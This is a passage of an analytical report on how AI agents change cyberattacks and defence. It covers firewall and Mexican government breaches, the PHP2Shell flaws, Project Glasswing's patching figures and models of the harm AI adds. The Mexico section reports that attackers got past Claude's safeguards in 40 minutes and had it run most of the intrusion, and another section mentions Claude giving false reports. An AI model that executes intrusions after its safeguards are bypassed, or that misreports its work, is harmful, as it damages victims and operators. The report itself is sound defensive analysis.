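The attacker then built a search engine that combined the newly stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks. Anonymous websites let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The search service is harder to explain without AI than the break-ins are, because lone hackers had broken into political organisations before, but few could also have built and run a service like this alone.

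Most think tanks would be poor targets for a ransomware gang, but GTG-50029 had political aims. Schneier had warned about attackers who aren't after money, though he was thinking of people who had never learned to hack. GTG-50029 wrote a custom tool to find exposed keys and ran a complicated operation for a month, which suggests considerable technical ability.

The case is weaker evidence about rare software because, although the campaign platform served a narrow market, WordPress is very widely used.

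Anthropic goes much further, concluding from its 2026 cases that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet and that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable". The second claim follows from the cost rule if the attacker can still collect the money, but Anthropic didn't count how many marginal organisations had been attacked. It also found that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, so an attacker with cheap agents may simply choose more victims of the same kind.

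### 600 firewalls in 55 countries

A campaign in early 2026 comes closer to indiscriminate attack. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These devices control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS judged the attacker's skill to be low to medium.

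The firewalls' owners had left the administration page open to the internet, protected only by a weak or reused password. The attacker used software to try common passwords on one device after another, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Criminals could guess passwords this way long before AI. This is a scalable attack in Herley's terms, so the 600 devices alone show little about what AI changed.

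AI helped the attacker more after the break-in. Programs written with AI extracted passwords from the stolen firewall settings and mapped the networks behind the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial models, and gave one of them the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked it how to reach more machines. At several organisations the attacker copied the entire database of staff login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which AWS considered possible preparation for ransomware.

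AWS could see all this because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a public server. The attacker's notes record many failures. Anything beyond the simplest automated methods usually failed because the victim had installed a fix or closed off a service. The attacker couldn't repair an exploit that didn't work, and described one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". When a network proved difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

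Ordinary precautions were enough, which is encouraging for a single organisation but less so for organisations as a group. A gang that has spent ten days on a victim has a reason to persist, but someone whose software has hundreds of other ways in can leave at the first obstacle. Attacks of this kind will therefore concentrate on organisations that haven't taken these precautions, many of which are small or short of money.

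AWS didn't break the victims down by size, so it's unclear how many small organisations were hit. Some of the 600 firewalls were in clusters that suggested a large network or a company running IT for several clients, so the number of organisations may be far lower than 600. Only some of those organisations suffered a deeper intrusion.

The geographical spread isn't new either. AWS found victims concentrated in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Northern Europe and Southeast Asia, which seems unlike the usual pattern of targeted crime. Before this, the Ghost ransomware group had already reached more than 70 countries using old flaws. To show that AI had opened up new countries to attack, researchers would need to find attackers doing more hands-on work in places where they had previously done little more than scan.

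### The breach of Mexican government bodies

An intrusion in Mexico involved much more work on each victim. The security firm Gambit Security found that somebody had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into government systems and steal personal data. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) records the theft of 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data.

News reports differ on some basic facts. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* and Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* cover Gambit's first announcement, from February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also draws on the technical report Gambit published in April.

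| | Coverage of the February announcement | Live Science, after the April report |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Ten government bodies and a financial institution | Nine government agencies |
| Duration | About a month | Two and a half months |
| Attackers | One hacker, according to Security Boulevard | A small group |

The team, whether one person or several, was small for the amount of work. Live Science reports that the attackers sent more than 1,000 instructions, which led to more than 5,000 commands. According to Gambit, Claude generated and ran about three-quarters of the activity on the victims' systems. Claude refused some requests, but the attackers got around its safeguards in 40 minutes.

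The widely repeated figure of 195 million stolen identities exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it must include duplicates, people who have died or something other than individual residents. Gambit had a commercial reason to want attention, since it had announced $61 million in funding the week before it publicised the breach. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. That supports the claim that someone misused Claude, but doesn't confirm how much data the attackers took.

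A national tax authority and an electoral institute are obvious targets, and skilled hackers would have wanted their data even without AI. But the attackers also broke into state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the water utility in Monterrey. If a break-in takes little extra human time, an attacker can add a lesser target like the water utility without giving up a valuable one like the tax authority.

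AI also reduced the work of interpreting the data the attackers stole. They built a program that sent data from 305 servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on it. They then gave those reports to Claude to help plan further steps. A registry's files are more useful to attackers who don't have to read them themselves, so the case supports the idea that AI can make a target more attractive by reducing the work after a break-in as well as the work of breaking in.

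### Whether small organisations are a growing share of victims

These cases cannot show whether small organisations now make up a larger share of victims, because companies publish the cases they find most striking. Answering that question requires figures collected in the same way before and after AI agents became common. Each of the usual sources misses some victims or mixes different kinds of attack.

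| Source of figures | Whom or what it counts | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Policyholders who claim | More small firms may have bought insurance |
| Incident responders | Clients who hire them | Firms that can't pay, or that a busy responder turns away, are missing |
| FBI complaints | Victims who report to the bureau | Publicity can increase reporting |
| British government breaches survey | Businesses that noticed a breach or attack | Mass phishing counts alongside hands-on break-ins |
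| Gangs' websites | Victims whom gangs name | Those who pay quickly may never appear |

Incident responders' figures became harder to interpret in October 2026, when some responders were turning victims away. If they prioritised large clients, the share of small firms in their records could have fallen even while more small firms were asking for help. Sophos' ransomware survey avoids that problem but leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, many of which attackers were thought to have ignored.

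The most useful figure would be the number of hands-on break-ins per 1,000 organisations in each size group. An insurer could estimate this by counting claims for network intrusions separately from those for phishing and payment fraud, then dividing by the number of policies. The insurer would also have to allow for changes in its customers' security, since insurers can refuse firms that lack basic protection.

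The evidence confirms part of the prediction. One person or a small team can now carry out tailored attacks on many organisations at once, including some that a profit-seeking criminal would have had little reason to choose. People with modest skill can also break into large numbers of weakly protected networks, although ordinary precautions often stop them.

It is plausible that criminals seeking money now attack small firms they would previously have ignored, because attempts now take little effort and stolen data and AI keys give attackers ways to profit without a large ransom. The 3AM affiliate's targeting of a group of British schools is consistent with this, but ransomware gangs attacked schools before AI. It is also plausible that attackers now target rare software more often, since agents can find flaws in it and the FBI says Artex is good at exploiting neglected systems. However,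 nobody has shown that such attacks are growing faster than attacks on popular products.

There is still not enough data to support the claim that small organisations, or newly targeted countries, account for a rising share of hands-on break-ins. Even a large rise in the total number of break-ins would not show that either group's share had grown.

### Who bears the loss

Even if small organisations' share of attacks hasn't changed, each attack can do them more damage. In *Who Pays?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Surnow forecasts that small firms and firms outside the United States will suffer the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks. Large companies offer bigger payouts but can afford better security, and their access to the best AI models may widen that security gap. The forecast applies best to losses as a share of what an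 organisation has, because large firms will often lose more in dollars. Surnow notes that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid hackers $19 million in 2026.

The $1.7 million average recovery cost in Sophos' survey would be 17% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million. A firm that small would probably pay less than the average, but even a third of that amount would be nearly 6% of its revenue, more than many businesses make in profit. Large companies can usually absorb such a cost, but Surnow warns that it could bankrupt a small one.

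Schools, clinics and local governments rarely close permanently after an attack, but the people who depend on them lose services. If a school can't restore its files, pupils lose coursework and teachers lose time. If a clinic's appointment system fails, patients wait longer. A water utility may keep supplying water but be unable to send bills or answer customers. Taxpayers usually pay for the repairs, so counts of ransom payments may not include the cost.

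Attacks also harm people who had no say in the organisation's security. GTG-50029 took student application records, including some about children, and information about political parties' donors and members. Donors and members can't make their political affiliation private again once it is published. A stolen contact list could lead to the arrest of a journalist's source or an activist living under a repressive government.

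In the days after the FBI's alert, journalists, activists and organisations in the Middle East and North Africa asked whether they should be afraid of Artex (Ghandour, 2026). In *ARTEX Didn't Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, published by the digital-rights group SMEX, Ghandour argues that attackers now need only hours to find and exploit the kind of lapse that once went months without consequences. Many of these groups have little money for a ransom, but a government or a hostile activist may want to know who they talk to.

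Poorer countries may also find recovery harder. Anthropic reports that the Russia-linked group GTG-20006 took registry data on more than half a million companies from the same North African authority that lost 300,000 identity records. A government can't issue new national identity numbers to hundreds of thousands of people as easily as a bank can replace a stolen payment card, which takes days. In Mexico, Gambit expected recovery to take weeks to months, and public trust to take years to return. An organisation without security staff, an insurer or a legal duty to report may never discover that it was attacked, so some losses among the poorest victims will go uncounted.

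## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The AI models that find software flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for the software's makers. A maker can fix a flaw for all users at once, including small organisations that will never hire a security expert, so better models could make hacking harder overall. Whether they do depends more on how quickly makers fix flaws and users install the fixes than on who finds more flaws.

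### The case for defenders

A software maker can run a model on its own code before release. Unlike an intruder in somebody else's network, it has the design documents and test systems, and it can try an attack repeatedly without setting off an alarm. Martin reports the NCSC's view that the "structural advantage" will stay with defenders because they run the systems and can monitor and change them, but only if they invest in doing so.

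Fixing a software flaw also protects users for longer than detecting malware does. The Russia-linked group GTG-20006 could rebuild its malware each time a security product recognised it, but rewriting malware doesn't restore a flaw that the software's maker has removed.

AI companies can also give defenders the strongest models first. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access to Mythos Preview while the public did not. Their head start was short. By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had finished the test network The Last Ones, though it still lagged at writing exploits. Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so a maker that used the full period could lose most of a three-month lead.

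### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

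Progress was slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

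A simple calculation shows why finding more flaws doesn't help much at that point. If a program has N flaws, defenders find a share d of them, and makers fix a share f of what defenders find, the number left is

**N × (1 − d × f)**

Suppose defenders find 90 of 100 flaws. If makers fix 14% of those, as with the 75 out of 530, about 87 flaws remain. If defenders found all 100 and makers still fixed 14%, 86 would remain. If defenders found only the original 90 but makers fixed 80% of them, 28 would remain.

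Anthropic expected the share to rise, because most of the 90-day periods had just begun. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. His doubts get some support from Garrity (2026), who examined the project's public records after nearly five months in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic then had 26,153 findings, and about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Its detailed ledger listed 202 fixes and its dashboard showed 421, both under 2% of the findings.

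That percentage makes the results look worse than they are, since many of the findings were unchecked and some will turn out to be wrong or trivial. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about flaws, but Anthropic gives the same explanation as his main one, that people have to check each report and there are too few people to do it.

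Companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Large vendors also sped up. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and Microsoft expected its updates to keep growing. The Linux kernel project's more than a thousand fixes in one month are part of the same increase. These totals show that software makers are finding and removing more flaws, but they don't show how many are left.

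### The British government's trial

The UK government has tried the same approach on its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used advanced models to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses. Using the models cost £13,000, about £32 per weakness. Staff time, which the centre didn't include, probably cost much more.

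The teams got the best results when they gave models narrow jobs and had them challenge one another. One team passed each piece of code through six stages, and a person then checked every line of the result. In another organisation's code, the search found that an outsider could post a specially written comment to run commands on the system that builds a key government service.

The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. This is a better record than Glasswing's in open-source projects, but the two are hard to compare because the government was fixing its own code and the trial covered software that had passed checks before publication. Older private systems may contain more flaws and be harder to repair. The centre plans to include private code in the next phase. Martin reports that another government test, Project DROMOS,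 has already moved from a four-week pilot to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems.

### Fixes that never get installed

A fix protects only the people who install it. In October 2026, security agencies from seven countries warned about hackers linked to the Chinese government. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) lists eight flaws, catalogued between 2014 and 2023. A state-backed group could still use flaws up to 12 years old, so finding new flaws faster would not have protected its victims.

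Publishing a fix can also put users who are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw, and AI can now do this for them. Anyone with a capable model can then look for the flaw on machines that still run the old version, even if nobody knew about it before the fix.

Some machines will never get a fix because their maker has closed, stopped supporting them or never built a way to update them. As AI gets better at finding flaws in these machines, their owners have to rely more on disconnecting or replacing them.

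### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Both sides of this argument apply to PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws are in PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use.

An outside audit drew attention to one of the PHP flaws in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's developers couldn't agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking other software and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own reviews.

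| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | A Calif researcher reports the flaws to PHP's developers |
| 25 September | The developers begin formal review of a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers |
| 18 October | The developers complete the fix |
| 20 October | Screenshots and a video leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |
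| 24 October | A researcher publishes evidence of a successful attack on a decoy server |
| 26 October | The US government gives federal agencies three days to install the fix |
| 29 October | News of a breach involving US government-affiliated servers appears |

The fix took ten weeks from the first report. It changed 390 files because much of PHP relied on the faulty way of handling memory shortages, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. During those weeks the developers shared the fix privately with large hosting companies and software distributors. The PHP Foundation accuses one distributor, Chainguard, of publishing software containing the fix before the official release, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting.

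At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaw before the leak. *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a security company's newsletter, notes that Amazon's decoy received its first attempt three days before the screenshots appeared. Nobody has established whether that attacker stole the details or found the flaw independently. Independent discovery is plausible, since several research teams found the flaw within months of one another. Amazon concluded that "an embargo protects defenders only until someone else finds the same bug".

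The wave of hacked websites that many people expected did not come. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that sent attack requests in the first five days, but half sent only one. A real attempt takes several requests to the same server, and only 24 addresses sent ten or more to any one of the company's sensors.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the calm in October to early work with large hosts, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The luck may have mattered more, since the exploits circulating in public didn't work on an ordinary PHP installation, and even an unpatched server was fairly safe from most attackers that week. With React2Shell, an earlier flaw in web software, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. The calm in October is therefore weak evidence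 that defenders could contain a flaw that is easy to exploit.

Harder exploits also give skilled groups an advantage over ordinary criminals. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports the security company Dream's claim that a suspected Chinese group had adapted PHP2Shell to one vendor's firewalls and combined it with a Linux flaw to get full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. If Dream is right, a state-linked group broke into 25 servers while most criminals were still trying exploits that failed.

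### Time to exploit and time to patch

As in the PHP case, attackers started before a fix existed for a 2026 flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) says they may have used the flaw for about two months before cPanel's maker released a fix in April. With a WordPress flaw in July, the fix came before the attacks, as is more common. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher found the flaw, says exploit code was public within hours of the fix and attacks began in less than two days. Regional Security Operations Center's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* gives a much shorter time for the same flaw, perhaps because it counts early probing as an attack.

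| Flaw | First known attack, compared with the release of the fix |
|---|---|
| cPanel | Up to 64 days before |
| PHP | 4 days before |
| WordPress | Between 90 minutes and 2 days after |

These cases are famous, so they make the usual gap look shorter than it is. Attackers ignore most flaws, and fixes that go in without trouble rarely get reported. But the cases show that a firm can't count on having the week that criminals used to need.

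Software makers take longer than that to produce a fix. The serious open-source flaws in Glasswing took two weeks on average to fix, and PHP took 71 days. Users then have to install the fix. *Reputation Radar #17* cites an estimate by the security company Qualys that only 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13%, had the fix 12 hours after its release. Attackers had already started by then, though 12 hours is not long. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that people running servers spent that day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked.

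The slowest users take months to fix their systems or never do. Security researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a fix.

### Why large makers can gain while small users lose

Suppose a software maker releases one update a month, and each flaw it fixes has a 2% chance of being useful to attackers. An update that fixes ten flaws has an 18% chance of including at least one useful flaw (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If AI helps the maker fix 200 flaws per update, the chance rises to 98%. Suppose also that AI cuts the time attackers need to turn a fix into an exploit from seven days to one. The table uses these illustrative figures to show how much of the time each firm is open to attack through a published flaw.

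| | Firm that installs within a day | Firm that takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fixes a month, exploit after 7 days | 0% | 14% |
| 200 fixes a month, exploit after 1 day | 0% | 95% |

The prompt firm removes 2,400 flaws a year instead of 120 and faces no new risk from the published fixes. The slow firm eventually gets the same fixes, but it is almost always a month behind, and nearly every month now includes something an attacker can use.

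The example overstates how much the extra fixes harm the slow firm, because it leaves out attackers who would have found some of the flaws anyway. If several teams can find the same PHP flaw within months, keeping it secret would not protect slow users for long. Slow users are worse off mainly because attackers have better models, and software makers can't solve that by fixing fewer flaws.

Small organisations sometimes get security fixes quickly. A dentist whose website runs on a large hosting company's servers may have received the PHP fix without hearing of the problem, while one with an old server in a cupboard had to notice the news, understand it and find someone to help. Somebody competent needs to install the fixes, and small organisations can pay a provider to do it, although a break-in at the provider would then expose all its customers.

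Renting doesn't help with equipment that is already in the building. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and office appliances. He considers these low risk as long as nobody can reach them from an untrusted network. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used versions that PHP's developers no longer fix. Their owners must replace the software, pay someone else to repair it or take it offline.

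Software makers can also have too few people. Whittaker says that PHP's bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors is not, and that the large companies that depend on it contribute little money. A company like Microsoft can assign engineers to handle a sudden increase in reports, but a volunteer project may have to ask people to stop sending them.

The British government is trying to help organisations that can't keep up alone. It has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations. Blocking an attack can protect a machine even when its weaknesses can't be fixed, so Cyber Shield may help users of old equipment more than the centre does.

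### How to tell whether the balance is turning

Software makers could better measure whether their software is getting safer by scanning each new version with the same model and the same budget. If the number of serious flaws fell from one version to the next, the maker would be removing them faster than its programmers were adding new ones. Stronger models would need a separate baseline, since they find flaws that weaker ones miss. The number of fixes is a poor guide, because it rises both when software is getting safer and when it turns out to have been worse than anyone thought.

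For users, the best measure is the number of days between the first working exploit and when half of the affected systems have the fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* covers part of this for PHP, with daily counts by country and version. Separate figures for hospitals, schools and small firms would show who is falling behind. Internet scans can overcount vulnerable systems, because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number, and can undercount them, because many vulnerable devices aren't visible from the internet.

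Even users who install updates promptly would be worse off if attackers were using a larger share of flaws before a fix existed. They would also be worse off if the number of confirmed flaws that makers know about but haven't fixed were growing, since anyone who found one independently could use it. If both the share and the number fell while slow users' exposure kept growing, defenders would be winning at finding and fixing flaws, and the remaining problem would be getting the fixes installed.

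## Estimating the added harm

To estimate how much harm AI adds, researchers split an attack into a few quantities, estimate each one with and without AI, and multiply them together, though many of the numbers are guesses. Counts of attacks and ransoms don't measure the added harm because some of those attacks would have happened without AI. Scores on test networks don't measure it either, because attacks on a test network cause no financial loss.

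### Nine scenarios and four factors

The ransomware gang that Murray and colleagues describe is one of nine attacks they modelled in December 2025. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most demanding, a state's top hacking unit steals missile designs from a defence contractor. For each scenario, the expected harm per year is

**attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

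The table shows some of the estimates for the ransomware gang without AI. The researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true value lies within each range.

| Factor | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that make this kind of attack | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 50–80% |
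| Chance that a victim pays | 30% | 15–50% |

Estimating even one factor, such as the figure of ten gangs, can involve a lot of guesswork. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assume that 200 of them are ten-person groups. Of those 200, they assume that 80 target firms of the right size, 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and about ten of the 32 get in through software flaws. Industry surveys support some of these assumptions but not others. Combining the lowest figures for gangs and attempts per gang gives 75 attempts a year, while combining the highest gives 20,000.

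The scenario is also very narrow. Ten gangs that each collect six ransoms of $100,000 a year take $6 million, less than 1% of the ransoms Chainalysis counted for 2025. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine scenarios together don't cover all cybercrime.

### How test scores become estimates of harm

To estimate what AI changes, the researchers ask experts how many attempts the gang would make each year if a model could solve a particular hacking problem and every easier one. They ask similar questions about the other factors. The problems come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a collection of real flaws for which software makers offered rewards.

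Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers.

The experts disagreed about what holds gangs back. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs, while others said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought faster technical work would lead to many more attempts, but others thought gangs would limit their attacks to avoid attracting the police. The pessimists and sceptics disagree about these same points, so the model can't settle their argument, though it can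 show how much each assumption affects the estimate.

The nine experts worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

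A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The simulation can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

### More attacks, or bigger victims?

Murray and colleagues measure the increase in the number of attacks as

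**volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)**

Suppose AI raises the number of gangs from 10 to 15 and each gang's attempts from 200 to 300 a year. Total attempts rise from 2,000 to 4,500 a year, so the volume uplift is 2.25. In the actual results, this uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for small groups that steal data using bought passwords.

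AI can also increase harm without adding any attempts. If it raised the chance of success at each of five stages of an attack by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the overall chance would rise by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Gains that look small when each stage is tested separately can therefore matter a good deal together.

With the AI models of autumn 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every problem in both tests. Which of the four factors contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts.

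That judgement looks doubtful after 2026. One ShinyHunters affiliate's agents took login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The simulated experts also thought AI could not overcome the barriers between well-separated parts of a network, however capable it became. GPT-6.2 Astra later moved between separately administered systems in every run of AISI's hardest test, although a misconfigured router helped it. The simulated experts did better on ransoms. They expected payments to depend mainly on the victim's finances and backups, and payments have fallen even as attacks have increased.

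Target uplift, the shift to larger or better-defended victims, is harder to measure. Murray and colleagues have no single formula for it, so they compare pairs of scenarios. In one pair, ransomware gangs attack either small firms or large companies. In the other, a state-linked group sabotages either a regional electricity company or one with up to nine million customers.

The estimates showed no clear target uplift for ransomware. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. The results for electricity were mixed. More attackers turned to large companies, but there was a smaller increase in successful attacks on them.

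None of this shows whether attackers will reach organisations they once left alone. The "small" firms in the model have revenue of at least $10 million and were already popular ransomware targets. The method is also hard to apply to victims that nobody used to attack, because their number of attempts without AI is zero and calculating volume uplift would mean dividing by it. Murray and colleagues say such cases need a different approach, because the experts would have to estimate the number of attacks with no past figure to start from.

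### Why the modelled espionage attacks fall

In the model, the most capable state hackers make fewer espionage attacks with the AI of autumn 2025 than they would without it, and the expected harm also falls.

One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of such skilled teams and sometimes mislead them. They expected the effect to be small, but it applied to several factors that are multiplied together. If all four factors fell by 5%, for example, their product would fall by 19%.

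The other reason is a fault in the method. The researchers calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as

**(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose there would most likely be ten attacks without AI, but there could be anywhere from one to 100. The average is 23.5. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI there will be between five and 20 attacks, most likely 12, which gives an average of 12.2. The expert's best guess is higher, but the average falls by nearly half because the expert gave a much narrower range. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often did this.

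The first reason had some support at the time, since the people behind the GTG-1002 operation had to check Claude's false reports. But they attacked about 30 organisations at once, and by 2026 the Russia-linked group GTG-20006 was leaving much of its work to AI agents. The modelled fall is poor evidence that AI makes spies less active. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on any of their exact figures.

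### A total in dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put a price on all the added harm. They start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each kind, the harm AI adds is

**q × N × P × H**

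N is the number of attempts per year without AI, and q is the extra attempts AI brings, as a fraction of N. P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and H is the damage if it does.

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the calculation is

**0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion**

In the estimate, AI adds 5,000 attempts to the existing 50,000, and 60% of the added attempts, or 3,000, succeed, costing $4 million each. The 60% success rate comes from AISI's test network The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview finished in six of ten tries. The researchers chose the 50,000, the 5,000 and the $4 million themselves.

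A second kind of attack, stealing data from large companies for extortion, uses the same success rate and adds $6 billion. Only these two figures change with the model's score on the range:

| Assumed model | Full runs of The Last Ones | The two attacks on large companies | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | None | $0 | $49.9 billion | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | $6 billion | $49.9 billion | $55.9 billion |
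| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | $18 billion | $49.9 billion | $67.9 billion |

Most of the total therefore doesn't depend on how well the model performs on the range. Phishing, common malware, payment fraud and ransomware against small firms contribute $49.65 billion even if the model never finishes the range. That may be reasonable, since writing a convincing email doesn't require being able to take over a network. But the range score, which is the best-measured input, determines only about a quarter of the largest total.

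The formula also leaves out AI's effect on attacks that would have happened anyway. Criminals who were already attacking large companies have as much reason to use AI as newcomers do. Anterola and colleagues assume that half of the existing 50,000 attempts on large companies succeed. If AI raised that rate to 60% as well, those attempts would cause another $20 billion of harm, increasing the estimate from $12 billion to $32 billion.

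### How much the total depends on judgement

The $500 billion starting point is the best-supported figure for overall harm, but it is still very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined victim surveys with security spending data. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many never report, and the FBI's figure doesn't cover the whole world.

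The division into ten kinds of attack has much weaker support. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers to add up to $500 billion. For example, they assume that small firms face 500,000 ransomware attempts a year, of which 100,000 succeed. Even if each of Murray and colleagues' 700 affiliates worked at the pace of a ten-person gang, they would make only 140,000 attempts a year, on victims of every size. Black Kite's highest monthly count was 861 ransomware victims, a rate of about 10,000 a year. Such counts miss many victims, but they would have to miss more than nine in ten for the assumption to be right.

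The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. Anterola and colleagues calculated the first six figures, and the last two come from putting different inputs into their formula.

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview available to the public | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
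| Defenders' AI prevents half of the added phishing, common malware, payment fraud and small-firm ransomware | $43.1 billion |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.32 billion |
| 8.4% of extra attempts on large companies succeed | $52.4 billion |
| The most skilled attackers run 70% more operations, with their usual success rate | About $131 billion |

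The 8.4% is Anterola and colleagues' alternative to the 60% from the range. They get it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, mostly taken from the small-firm ransomware model. They acknowledge that the two figures should measure the same thing but don't resolve the difference. The 60% is probably too high for a company that monitors its network, since nobody was defending The Last Ones. The 8.4% describes a gang without AI, so it is probably too low for a gang with a capable model.

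The estimate depends most on who can use the model. The headline figure assumes that anyone can use it through the internet, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If only vetted customers have access, the figure is more than 200 times lower, but it depends on how many criminals would get past the checks, which Anterola and colleagues guessed without any measurements.

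### Whether skilled attackers gain so little

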